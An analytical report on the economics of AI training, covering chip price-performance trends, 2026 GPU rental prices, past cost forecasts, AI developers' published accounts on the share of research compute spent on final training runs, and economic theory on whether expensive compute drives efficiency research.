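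Epoch AI weighted each type of chip by its share of buyers' spending and found that performance per dollar rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% interval 36% to 66%), after adjusting for inflation. It barely changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar.

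Performance here means operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. A chip that does twice as many 8-bit as 16-bit operations per second therefore scores the same in both formats. A developer who can train in 8-bit gains that factor of two on top of the 49%.

### Rents in 2026

These figures stop at the end of 2025, and chip rents have since risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports surge pricing in the rental market. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks the posted prices of 75 providers, shows that the median hourly rent for the newest chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The median rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips released between 2020 and 2023, which include the A100 and H100, and fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older chips.

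The jump in rent for the newest chips overstates the increase, because that group now includes Nvidia's B300, which nobody could rent in October 2024. The smaller rise, 19% for the group that includes the H100, is better evidence. An H100 does no more operations in an hour than it did two years ago, so if its rent has risen as much as its group's, computing on it now costs 19% more.

This hardly affects the long-run trend, and a laboratory that owns its chips or signed a long contract earlier may not have paid more. But it makes the amortized estimates for 2026 less reliable, because their formula assumes that a chip loses about 28% of its value each year, which is hard to reconcile with rising rents for chips three to six years old.

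### How the forecasts fared

The 2023 study made two forecasts, one by extending a fitted trend and one by rough judgement, and the judgement was more accurate. Extending the slow trend for large systems gave a cost of $80 million for a large training run by the start of 2030, but at least two models had cost more than that by the middle of 2025. Cottier could hardly have predicted this from the data, in which the most expensive system was Google's Minerva, at $3.27 million. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 five months before the study came out but had not yet announced it.

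Cottier forecast that the most expensive run of 2025 would cost $380 million, with a 90% interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion, after adjusting the figures by judgement. Epoch AI later estimated that year's largest known runs at about $390 million for GPT-4.5 and $490 million for Grok 4. The forecast was close to these estimates, though the comparison is loose because Cottier's figure covers only the cost of chips.

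Cottier and colleagues started from GPT-4's amortized cost of $40 million. From March 2023 to the start of 2027 is 3.8 years:

$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

Using the two ends of their interval, 2.0 and 2.9, gives $560 million and $2.3 billion.

Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's data shows a record training cost of roughly $400 million in July 2026. The earlier trend of 2.4-fold growth a year would have reached about $740 million by then. The record has risen tenfold in the 40 months since GPT-4, almost exactly doubling each year, which suggests that growth has slowed.

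That conclusion depends on where the measurement ends. The chart shows the highest cost so far, so it stays flat until a more expensive model enters the database. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, so the record most likely dates from July 2025. From GPT-4 to that month, the highest cost grew about 2.7-fold a year, slightly faster than the trend. The chart may be flat for the following year only because several leading developers have stopped publishing the details outsiders need to estimate the cost of the largest runs.

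The chart and the 2024 forecast both use amortized cost in 2023 dollars, but the way it is calculated has probably changed. Epoch AI reports $490 million for Grok 4 both from rental prices and from depreciation plus power, although for earlier models the rental figure was about twice the other. Applying the 2024 formula to Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours, at $30,000 per H100, gives about $320 million including power, or $300 million in 2023 dollars. That is seven or eight times the cost of GPT-4, or growth of 2.4-fold a year, which matches the old trend.

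Epoch AI's dashboard gives a faster rate, 3.5-fold a year. Dividing the 5-fold annual growth in language models' compute by the 1.49-fold annual growth in chip performance per dollar gives a similar figure, about 3.4. But if costs had grown 3.5-fold a year since GPT-4, the record would be about $2.6 billion by July 2026, more than five times the highest central estimate for any named model. The evidence from individual models supports growth of 2.4- to 2.7-fold a year up to the middle of 2025, but is inconclusive for the period since.

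Amodei expected much faster growth. In August 2023, as Meyer reports, he suggested that models costing more than $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model". In April 2024 he said developers were likely to spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year, and up to $10 billion within the next two years.

No public estimate supports this for 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs for all the models OpenAI released from that year's work, including GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million in total. The $10 billion forecast looks further from being met, since the highest central estimate for any model is about a twentieth of that.

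Amodei may have meant something broader than the final run, and on that reading he was roughly right. Cottier and colleagues take his April 2024 statement to refer to amortized cost, but Amodei also knew what his own company was about to spend on experiments and clusters. The whole cluster used to train GPT-4 already cost close to $1 billion. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) describes clusters costing on the order of $10 billion as already under construction in May 2025.

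A leading laboratory can easily afford a $1 billion training run in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A $1 billion run would be about a tenth of that quarter's spending. The quarterly total also includes the cost of serving customers, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic has trained a model at that price.

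Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that the cluster used for the largest training run would cost $200 billion by 2030, with investment growing about 3-fold a year and training compute 4.6-fold. The figure is $30 billion in its more cautious scenario and about $1 trillion in its most aggressive. These are the prices of buying the whole cluster. GPT-4's cluster cost about twenty times as much as its training run, and at that ratio a run on a $200 billion cluster would cost about $10 billion.

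The ratio is likely to shrink as runs get longer, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier models to reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. To maintain that growth without lengthening runs further, developers would have to increase the number of chips in a run about 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold, and the cost of clusters would rise faster.

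## What company accounts show about spending

Nearly all the training costs above are outsiders' estimates for single models. In 2026 company accounts also became available, mostly because several AI developers prepared to sell shares to the public and had to publish prospectuses, which set out their finances for investors. Accounts show a company's actual total spending in a period, but not the cost of any one model. Combining them with the estimates gives a rough idea of how much of a laboratory's research computing goes into the models it releases.

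### The share that goes into final runs

Denain and Wu made this comparison in March 2026 for OpenAI and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. For each company they calculated:

final-run share = estimated cost of final training runs ÷ spending on R&D compute

Final runs here include post-training, and R&D compute is all the computing a company uses for research and training, but not for serving customers.

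| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | about $500 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |

For every dollar OpenAI spent on final training runs, it spent more than nine on other research computing. The equivalent figure was about seven dollars for Z.ai and about three and a half for MiniMax.

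The R&D totals for the two Chinese companies come from the prospectuses they published before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. OpenAI's total is less certain. Epoch AI took it from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which relied on projections for the last quarter. According to those reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing for training, plus $1 billion on computing for research "amortized over multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years, so actual research spending was $2 billion. If it meant three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final-run share 8%. If the $1 billion was the whole amount, the share would be 12%.

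OpenAI's audited accounts, which became public later, show that its entire R&D expense for 2024, including salaries, was $7.81 billion. If $5 billion of that went on computing, $2.8 billion would be left for staff and everything else, which is plausible. Even if all of it had gone on computing, final runs would have made up about 6% of the total.

The estimate for the final runs is the less reliable half of the calculation. GPT-4.5 accounts for roughly four-fifths of OpenAI's $500 million, while GPT-4o, another large model of that year, probably cost about $30 million. If GPT-4.5 cost $1.2 billion, the top of its range, the final-run share would be about 26% instead of 9.6%, which is still a minority.

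### How the periods match

A company pays for a model's computing before it releases the model, so Denain and Wu compared each period's spending with the releases of a period that begins and ends three months later. For example, they compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025. Epoch AI had used the same lag for OpenAI.

Three months is reasonable for the final run, but probably too short for much of the research behind it. Suppose the experiments for a model take place a year before its final run, and research spending grows 2.5-fold a year, as OpenAI's total R&D expense did between 2024 and 2025. The experiments behind the 2024 runs would then have cost about $1.8 billion instead of $4.5 billion, and the final runs would make up 22% of the combined cost. A year may be too long, but any extra lag raises the final runs' share when spending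 is growing fast, because part of each year's research spending is for the next year's models.

The figures for the Chinese companies have smaller problems. Z.ai's total covers only fees paid to outside computing providers, not hardware it owns, so its true final-run share is probably a little lower. For MiniMax, two Epoch AI publications disagree. A separate Epoch AI breakdown of company spending gives $142 million of R&D compute for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu report for the twelve months to the same date. If the nine-month figure is correct, the twelve-month total is too low and MiniMax's final-run share is below 22.6%.

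### The simulation and the video model

Neither Chinese company has disclosed the rental price or the utilization needed to convert training compute into dollars, so Denain and Wu used a Monte Carlo simulation. It draws each unknown at random from a plausible range, calculates the total cost, and repeats this 50,000 times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

In the simulation, 80% of draws put the price between $1.50 and $3 per chip-hour, and 80% put pretraining utilization between 15% and 35%, with a tenth of the draws below each range and a tenth above. A run at $3 and 15% utilization costs 4.7 times as much as the same run at $1.50 and 35%. Each draw applied the same price and utilization to all models, on the assumption that both depend mainly on the market and the period. This rightly makes the result look less certain than separate draws for each model would,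 because overestimates for some models would then offset underestimates for others.

MiniMax's high share depends on the video generator Hailuo 02, which makes up roughly half of the estimated cost of the company's final runs. Denain and Wu consider their rough estimate of $18 million reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's 2025 revenue. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's final-run share drops to 12.2% (90% interval 6.4% to 23.5%), close to the shares of the other two companies. This is a lower bound because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves the research on Hailuo in the total.

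Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to use more of their computing for final runs, since they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. Only MiniMax fits this pattern, assuming the Hailuo estimate is about right.

### Dollars and operations

These are all shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP probably differ. Chips that run experiments spend more time idle, waiting between runs or recovering from failed jobs, so each dollar buys fewer operations. If all chips rent for the same price, but final runs use 30% of their peak speed and other research uses 15%, a company that spends 10% of its money on final runs would perform 18% of its operations in them.

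Spending is the right measure for a claim about cost. But multiplying GPT-4.5's training compute by ten is not a sound way to estimate how many operations OpenAI used for research.

At these three companies, total R&D compute cost four to ten times as much as the final training runs. Cottier and colleagues assumed a lower factor, 1.2 to 4, for developing a single model. The figures are compatible because a company's total also includes abandoned models, basic research and preparation for later models. A laboratory could perhaps have developed one particular model for two or three times the cost of its final run, but it would also have spent money on this other work.

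### OpenAI in 2025

The audited accounts come from Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Financial Times independently verified them, and Stan (2026) reports the newspaper's matching figures in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

| OpenAI, billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
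| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.0 |

Cost of revenue is the direct cost of providing what a company sells, which for OpenAI includes the computing used to answer customers' requests. OpenAI spent far more on research and development than on this in both 2024 and 2025. The research and development share of total costs fell from 63% in 2024 to 56% in 2025, although the amount spent grew 2.5-fold.

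These R&D totals include salaries and other expenses, so they don't measure R&D compute alone. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which rents it data centers, are a closer measure. In 2025, OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft were $17.2 billion, of which it recorded $10.59 billion as research and development and $6.05 billion as cost of revenue. Zitron guesses that the $10.59 billion most likely paid for training. It probably also paid for experiments, because OpenAI has run those in Microsoft's data centers too.

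If so, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute at least doubled in a year, from about $5 billion to $10.59 billion with Microsoft plus whatever it spent with other providers. The most expensive final training run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, at $490 million. A run that expensive would be less than 5% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending with Microsoft.

OpenAI's widely reported net loss of $38.5 billion is a poor measure of the cost of AI. It is larger than everything OpenAI spent that year because it includes an accounting loss of $41.55 billion from changes in the value of financial instruments. Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 is mostly an accounting loss of the same kind.

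### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus, published on October 26, 2026, reports compute and infrastructure as one expense (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). This expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). An amendment on November 2 added the third quarter, when the expense was $9.863 billion, more than in the whole first half (Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*).

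Josh You (2026) finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that, over a longer period, OpenAI's computing spending has grown about threefold a year, compared with fourfold for Anthropic.

Some of Anthropic's latest increase reflects higher prices. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its third-quarter expense, on computing rented at short notice. Anthropic says this costs significantly more than comparable computing under its multi-year contracts. The expense rose by about three-quarters from the second quarter to the third, but the amount of computing must have risen by less, unless other prices fell.

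The compute and infrastructure line does not separate training, research and serving costs. Sacra notes that because the line includes more than the cost of serving customers, it doesn't establish a gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs.

The best available breakdown of compute spending is for 2025 and relies on press reports. Using figures from The Information, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute that year and $2.7 billion on inference, the computing that serves customers. R&D was about 60% of the $6.8 billion total.

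The prospectus provides a check on that total. Anthropic's compute expense for the first nine months of 2025 was $4.381 billion. Its revenue in the fourth quarter was $2.04 billion, and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that it earned 67 to 69 cents for each dollar it spent on computing that quarter, which implies an expense of about $3 billion. The year's total was therefore about $7.4 billion. The press-based estimate was about 8% too low, which is close enough to make its split credible, although the check doesn't test the split directly.

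It may also be possible to split the 2026 compute expense indirectly. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, refers to a margin of 85%. If that is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving paying customers, and if it held throughout the first half of the year, serving cost $2.4 billion. The remaining $6.5 billion, or 73% of the compute expense, would then cover research, training and any unpaid use. But the press reports behind the 2025 estimate put the gross margin at only 40%, and companies define margins differently, so these numbers are only illustrative.

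### What Anthropic means by "compute efficiency"

In its prospectus, Anthropic uses the term "compute efficiency" for a financial ratio:

compute efficiency = revenue ÷ compute and infrastructure expense

Anthropic's ratio of revenue to computing costs was just under 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025, about 1.4 in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.08 in the second. It fell to 1.72 in the third, when computing cost 58% of revenue, according to Dina (2026), *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*.

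This ratio can change even when algorithmic efficiency does not, so its rough tripling in six months and later fall don't show that algorithms improved and then got worse. More customers raise the ratio. Lower prices reduce it, at least until usage catches up, and Anthropic estimates that price cuts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second quarter and the third.

The higher price of short-term rentals could explain the whole decline if it was roughly 50% above long-term prices. At long-term prices, the $5.0 billion of short-term computing would then have cost about a third less, and the ratio would have stayed at 2.08.

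An advance in training methods might not change the ratio. If Anthropic spent the savings on larger models, its expense would stay the same, and the ratio would rise only if those models later brought in more revenue.

Anthropic tells investors that it is working to improve the ratio. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes one result, software that distributes Anthropic's work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The company says the software took years of significant investment to build and helps keep costs down. This is good evidence that a large computing bill leads to work on saving money. However, such software mainly makes each operation cheaper, which is not an algorithmic gain.

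### How much of the spending is efficiency research

The accounts suggest a larger incentive to improve efficiency than the cost of final training runs alone would. A new method that cut the cost of OpenAI's final runs by a tenth in 2024 would have saved $50 million. Many experiments are themselves small training runs, so the same method might also have made them cheaper. Cutting the cost of all other R&D compute by a tenth would have saved another $450 million. The true value lies between $50 million and $500 million, because some of that other compute generates data or tests finished models. Where a company has signed contracts it can't cancel, a saving frees chips for other work but does not reduce the bill. Tully puts such contracts at 70% of Anthropic's large computing deals by value.

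This favors the effort claim, that high cost raises the amount of work put into efficiency, because the reward for saving compute is several times larger than the price of one run suggests. Companies use the 77% to 90% of R&D compute outside final runs partly to improve efficiency, but also to generate synthetic data, develop new capabilities and test whether promising ideas still work at larger scale. No company publishes how much goes to each use.

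Even a laboratory's own records might not show how much it spends on algorithmic efficiency, because one experiment can serve several purposes. Researchers who train a new network design at five different sizes are testing both whether it saves compute and whether the saving holds as the model grows. Synthetic data can let a model reach the same score with less training, or teach it a skill it could not learn from ordinary text.

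MiniMax and Z.ai both spend more on computing for research than on staff. MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on all staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million, respectively, in the first half of that year. A company that wants to expand its efficiency research therefore needs compute for it as well as researchers, and can't use that compute for anything else.

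Figures from three companies give little support to the idea that expensive final runs push laboratories into more research. If they did, companies with costlier runs should devote a larger share of their computing to research. OpenAI has the largest share, at about 90%, but Z.ai reached 88% even though its final runs for a whole year cost about $27 million in total, a small fraction of the cost of GPT-4.5. Three companies are too few for a proper test, and other differences between them could hide an effect.

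Testing the diversion claim, that high cost moves money away from scale, requires comparing the share of a company's spending that goes to final runs across several years. A falling share would mean that money was moving from final runs into research, although not necessarily into research on efficiency. Only one year of data is currently available for each company.

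## What economic theory predicts

Economists have asked for almost a century whether an expensive input, usually labor or energy, leads companies to find ways to use less of it. Their answer depends on why the input is expensive.

### Induced innovation

The economist John Hicks proposed in 1932 that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention", and that the inventions would use less of whichever input had become relatively expensive. Economists call this hypothesis induced innovation.

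*When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) recounts the best-known historical cases. H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that American manufacturers mechanized faster than British ones in the nineteenth century because American labor was scarcer and more expensive. Robert Allen made a similar argument about the spinning jenny, which spread quickly in eighteenth-century Britain but much more slowly in France and India, where lower wages meant the machine saved less money.

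Hicks's hypothesis concerns relative prices, and a training bill can rise without any change in those. Suppose two laboratories' bills each rise from $100 million to $200 million, the first because the price it pays per chip-hour has doubled and the second because it bought twice as many chip-hours at the old price. A chip-hour now costs the first laboratory twice as much relative to an hour of a researcher's time, so it has a new reason to replace computing with research. The second faces the same trade-off as before and spent more because more computing was worth buying at the old price.

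The actual growth in training costs looks like the second case, except that the price of each operation fell. Unless researchers' pay fell just as fast, relative prices alone should have made laboratories less careful with computing.

### The price effect and the market-size effect

Acemoglu's models of directed technical change, which date from 1998, give the hypothesis its modern form. Hémous and Olsen (2021), in *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics*, set out a standard version. Inventors can improve the technology for either of two inputs, and they choose the one that promises more profit. If the inputs are computing (C) and labor (L), and research is equally difficult for both, the reward for improving computing relative to labor is:

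relative reward = (p_C ÷ p_L)^(1/β) × (C ÷ L) × (A_C ÷ A_L)

Here p is the price of what each input produces, A is the current state of the input's technology, and β is a constant between 0 and 1. The first term is the price effect, which makes an improvement worth more when what the input produces is expensive. The second is the market-size effect, which makes an improvement worth more when people use a lot of the input, because the same invention works on every unit. A scarce input is expensive but little used, so the price effect raises the value of improving it while the market-size effect lowers it.

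Which effect wins depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If the relative price of an input rises by 1%, buyers use σ% less of it relative to the other. Once prices have adjusted, the formula reduces to:

relative reward = (A_C × C ÷ (A_L × L))^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so halving the supply of computing doubles the reward for improving it. If σ is 2, the exponent is 0.5, and the same shortage cuts the reward by 29%. Scarcity therefore directs invention toward an input only if that input is hard to replace. For example, Hémous and Olsen cite an estimate that other inputs can barely replace energy in the short run, and energy-saving technology advanced rapidly after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

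They also describe what happens if a hard-to-replace resource stays at a constant price, however much of it people buy. In the long run, all innovation then goes into saving labor rather than the resource. The price of computing has fallen, which is even more favorable to buyers than a constant price.

However, we can also read the formula in terms of spending, since price times quantity is the total amount spent. The economist Charles Kennedy showed in 1964 that the reward for improving an input depends on its share of costs. In the constant-price case, the resource's share shrinks until inventors no longer find it worth improving, but at AI companies computing has become a very large share of costs (MiniMax and Z.ai spend more on computing for research than on staff). The second laboratory therefore has a market-size reason to save computing, even without a price reason.

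### A test with energy prices

The energy crises of the 1970s sharply raised energy prices, which gave economists a chance to test induced innovation. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), David Popp used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to measure how inventors responded. He counted energy patents as a share of all patents so that general changes in how often inventors sought patents would not distort the result. He also tracked how often later patents cited earlier ones to measure how useful existing knowledge was to inventors.

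Patenting responded quickly to energy prices, with solar energy patent applications rising from 10 in 1972 to 218 in 1975. *Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003) reports that, across 11 technologies, the long-run elasticity of energy's share of patents with respect to energy prices was 0.354. A doubling of energy prices would therefore raise that share by about 28%, with about 60% of the increase occurring within five years.

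Patenting in most of the technologies also peaked early, in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Later energy patents received fewer citations, which Popp takes as a sign that inventors had used up the better ideas. An earlier version of the study (Popp, 1999, *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*) suggests that part of the first wave consisted of existing ideas that became worth selling only at high energy prices. The speed claim therefore calls for caution, because some of the savings after a price shock may come from knowledge that already existed.

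New technology accounted for only about a third of the change in energy use that followed a change in price. The rest came from using other inputs instead.

A later study of the car industry provides better evidence that prices caused the inventions. Carmakers sell in different countries, so a rise in one country's fuel price affects some of them more than others. Hémous and Olsen report that a 1% rise in the fuel price a firm faced increased its patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen engines by about 1%, and reduced its patents on conventional engines by about 0.5%. Firms also tended to keep inventing in the field where they already had experience. Sara Hooker similarly argued that AI chips keep researchers using the methods that run well on them.

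These results support Hicks, but they don't apply to AI as the popular claim assumes. At recent rates, the price of a computing operation falls to about a ninth of its starting level in four years. If research into saving compute responded to price as energy patents did, its share of inventive effort would fall by more than half. Any increase in effort must come from something other than price, such as the growing quantity of computing.

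### A model of one developer's budget

A simple model can separate the effects of price, budget and scarcity. It is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates for any real company. A developer has a budget B. It spends R on efficiency research and the remaining B − R on a training run, at a price p per operation:

effective compute = R^λ × (B − R) ÷ p

The first part, R^λ, is algorithmic efficiency, which rises by λ% when research spending rises by 1%. With λ at 0.25, doubling the research budget makes training 1.19 times as efficient. The second part is the physical compute of the run.

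At the best split, moving one more dollar from the run to research changes nothing. The percentage gain in efficiency from that dollar, λ ÷ R, then equals the percentage loss of physical compute, 1 ÷ (B − R). Solving for R gives:

R ÷ B = λ ÷ (1 + λ)

If λ is 0.25, research gets a fifth of the budget, which is $100 million out of $500 million or $1 billion out of $5 billion. This share does not depend on the budget B or the price of computing p. A tenfold increase in the budget therefore means ten times as much money for efficiency research, so the effort claim holds, but the developer does not shift any share of its spending from scale to research. If the price of computing doubles, the developer spends the same amount on research and gets half as much effective compute.

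In this model, efficiency improves as budgets grow because the developer has more money for research. If the budget rises 2.4-fold a year, the measured growth rate of training costs, efficiency rises 1.24-fold a year. A developer whose budget stayed flat while computing became more expensive would see no such gain.

Changing one assumption at a time produces different results:

| Case | Budget | Research | Run |
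|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | $500 million | $100 million | $400 million |
| Ten times the budget | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Price of computing doubles | $500 million | $100 million | $400 million |
| Chips for the run rationed to $200 million | $500 million | $300 million | $200 million |
| All chips rationed to $200 million, research needs chips | $500 million | $40 million | $160 million |
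| Larger runs bring smaller returns | $500 million | $167 million | $333 million |
| Price doubles, research replaces compute easily | $500 million | $167 million | $333 million |
| Price doubles, research replaces compute poorly | $500 million | $75 million | $425 million |

If chips are rationed so that the developer can get only $200 million worth for its run, and it has no better use for the rest of its money, it spends the remaining $300 million on research. Algorithmic efficiency rises 1.32-fold, but the run is half the size, so effective compute still falls by a third and the model is worse.

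The result reverses if research needs the same scarce chips. The developer then divides its limited supply of chips in the same proportions as it would have divided its budget, and research gets only $40 million worth of computing. Efficiency ends up 20% lower than without the shortage, and $300 million goes unspent. A real laboratory would fall between these two cases, since it could spend some of that money on more researchers, who might get more out of each experiment.

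**Flattening returns.** High spending itself pushes a larger share of the budget toward efficiency only if each quadrupling of a run's physical compute raises its contribution by a smaller proportion than the one before. If every quadrupling doubled the contribution, perhaps because good training data is running out, research would get a third of the budget instead of a fifth, whatever the budget's size. But if computing beyond $1 billion added nothing, a developer with $5 billion would put $4 billion into research, while one with $500 million would not change its plans.

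To change how a developer divides its budget, the flattening must also affect physical compute more than it affects algorithms. If customers care less about each further gain in effective compute, physical compute and algorithmic research lose value together. The developer may then cut its total budget, but it has no reason to divide it differently.

The basic model assumes that research and compute substitute for each other with an elasticity of exactly one, so the price of compute does not affect how the developer splits its budget between them. (This differs from the elasticity between computing and labor in Acemoglu's models, because here research is a way to replace compute.) In a more general version with elasticity s, the ratio of research spending to spending on the training run is proportional to p^(s − 1), where p is the price of compute. If s is 2, doubling the price doubles the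 ratio, and research spending rises to $167 million. If s is 0.5, research spending falls to $75 million, because research is a poor substitute for compute and the developer covers part of the higher price from its research budget.

In practice, the price of an operation has been falling. When it halves, the developer's research spending drops to $56 million if research can easily replace chips, and rises to $131 million if it can't. The easier the substitution, the more a fall in the price of computing shifts spending away from efficiency research. Estimates of this elasticity of substitution for AI laboratories conflict.

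The model omits a great deal, including the fact that one discovery can be used in many later runs. It also can't be fitted to the company accounts, because they don't separate efficiency research from other R&D compute. If all the R&D compute outside final runs went to efficiency research, λ would have to be between three and nine.

### What a saving is worth

The market-size effect means that more efficiency projects become worth doing as training runs grow. A method that saves 20% of the compute is worth $20 million on a $100 million run and $200 million on a $1 billion run. If the method costs $50 million to develop, it pays for itself only if the run costs more than $250 million.

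The best theoretical argument for the effort claim is that an idea costs the same to find however many chips later use it. A cheaper supplier or a better building is different, because a company has to pay for it again as it expands. The argument holds whether the company's bill is large because prices are high or because it buys a lot.

The argument does not support the diversion claim, because the developer of the $1 billion run can spend the saving on more scale. It will do so if the better model is worth more than $200 million to it.

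A method's value also depends on how long it stays useful. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked models sold through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models. A leading model lost 96% of its share of revenue within a year, mostly to newer models from rivals. The capability that a company carried over into its next models lost only about 40% to 50% of its value a year. That capability includes more than training methods, but the comparison suggests that a company can expect to use a good method in more than one run, even though each model soon becomes obsolete.

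Rivals that learn of a more efficient training method can use it too, and the inventor earns nothing from their savings. In Popp's energy data, the median patent saved $14.5 million across the industries that used it, while those industries spent an average of $2.25 million on research per patent. When inventors capture only part of the benefit, they do less research than the total savings would justify. This problem is smaller for a developer with a very large training run, because it captures so much of the saving itself.

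### How efficiency can raise spending

The arguments so far concern how cost affects efficiency. A 2025 Epoch AI essay argues for an effect in the other direction, in which better algorithms lead companies to spend more on computing. The essay was a response to predictions that DeepSeek's efficient models would reduce demand for chips.

Greater computing efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget achieves more, which benefits the largest developers as well. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020) introduced these concepts for training data, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) applied them to computing.

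Image recognition is an extreme example of the access effect. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but $5 in 2021, because algorithms improved and hardware became cheaper.

Epoch AI argues that the performance effect makes larger runs more worthwhile. Some methods mainly have an access effect. One is distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. By contrast, a new network design that still helps at the largest scale gives the richest developers a reason to spend more.

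The essay's third concept, the substitution effect, concerns the use of finished models. When AI services become cheaper and better, customers buy them in place of other things, including human labor. If customers replace enough of those things with AI, total spending on AI rises even though each service costs less.

The case for the performance effect is less complete than the essay suggests. Epoch AI supports it with scaling laws, which show that more compute improves a model. They don't show that the improvement is worth the price. Whether an efficient method makes a developer spend more depends on how the value of a model grows with effective compute. In this illustration, the developer chooses the budget that leaves the largest profit after paying for the run:

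| Value of the model | Best training budget after efficiency doubles |
|---|---|
| Grows with the square root of effective compute | Doubles |
| Grows by the same amount with every tenfold increase | Does not change |
| Approaches a ceiling, with the gap halving at each doubling | Falls by 29% |

In the first row, the new method raises the return on an additional dollar of computing. In the third row, the method lowers that return because it has already brought the model so close to the ceiling.

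The middle row matches Amodei's round numbers, in which each tenfold increase in cost lets a model solve another 20% of coding tasks. If revenue were proportional to the percentage of tasks solved, better algorithms would not change training budgets. Amodei says companies respond to better algorithms by spending more, which makes sense if the last 20% of tasks is worth much more than the first, or if customers pay mainly for the best model available. The rapid loss of revenue share that Zhang and colleagues measured is consistent with the second explanation.

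The same distinction determines whether scarce chips speed up progress overall. Contrary to the popular view, Acemoglu found that scarcity of an input encourages technological advances only if they reduce what an additional unit of that input contributes, and discourages them if they increase it. He was studying labor, but the mathematics applies to any input. In the first row of the table, a better algorithm makes each chip more valuable, so a developer with few chips gains less from finding one. A shortage of chips raises the reward for better algorithms only in the third row.

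The rationed developer in the budget model behaved differently because it had to spend its whole budget on AI. A company that can return money to investors may respond to a shortage by doing less research as well.

### The Jevons paradox

Many commentators, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered the DeepSeek predictions by citing the Jevons paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total consumption. Efficiency makes whatever the resource produces cheaper, so people buy more. Economists call this additional demand the rebound effect. The paradox occurs only if the rebound is larger than the original saving.

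Epoch AI agrees with the conclusion about AI spending but doubts the analogy, for two reasons. First, economists dispute whether the paradox holds even for energy today, and most studies find that greater efficiency reduces total energy use despite some rebound. Second, no economic law implies that what happens in one market will happen in another. More efficient use of water has often raised consumption, whereas better fuel economy in cars mostly saves fuel.

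The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. As *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) explains, total spending rises as the price falls only if this elasticity is above one. If a new method halves the compute needed for each answer and the saving reaches customers, then at an elasticity of 1.2, customers buy 2.3 times as many answers and total compute rises by 15%. At an elasticity of 0.5, total compute falls by 29%.

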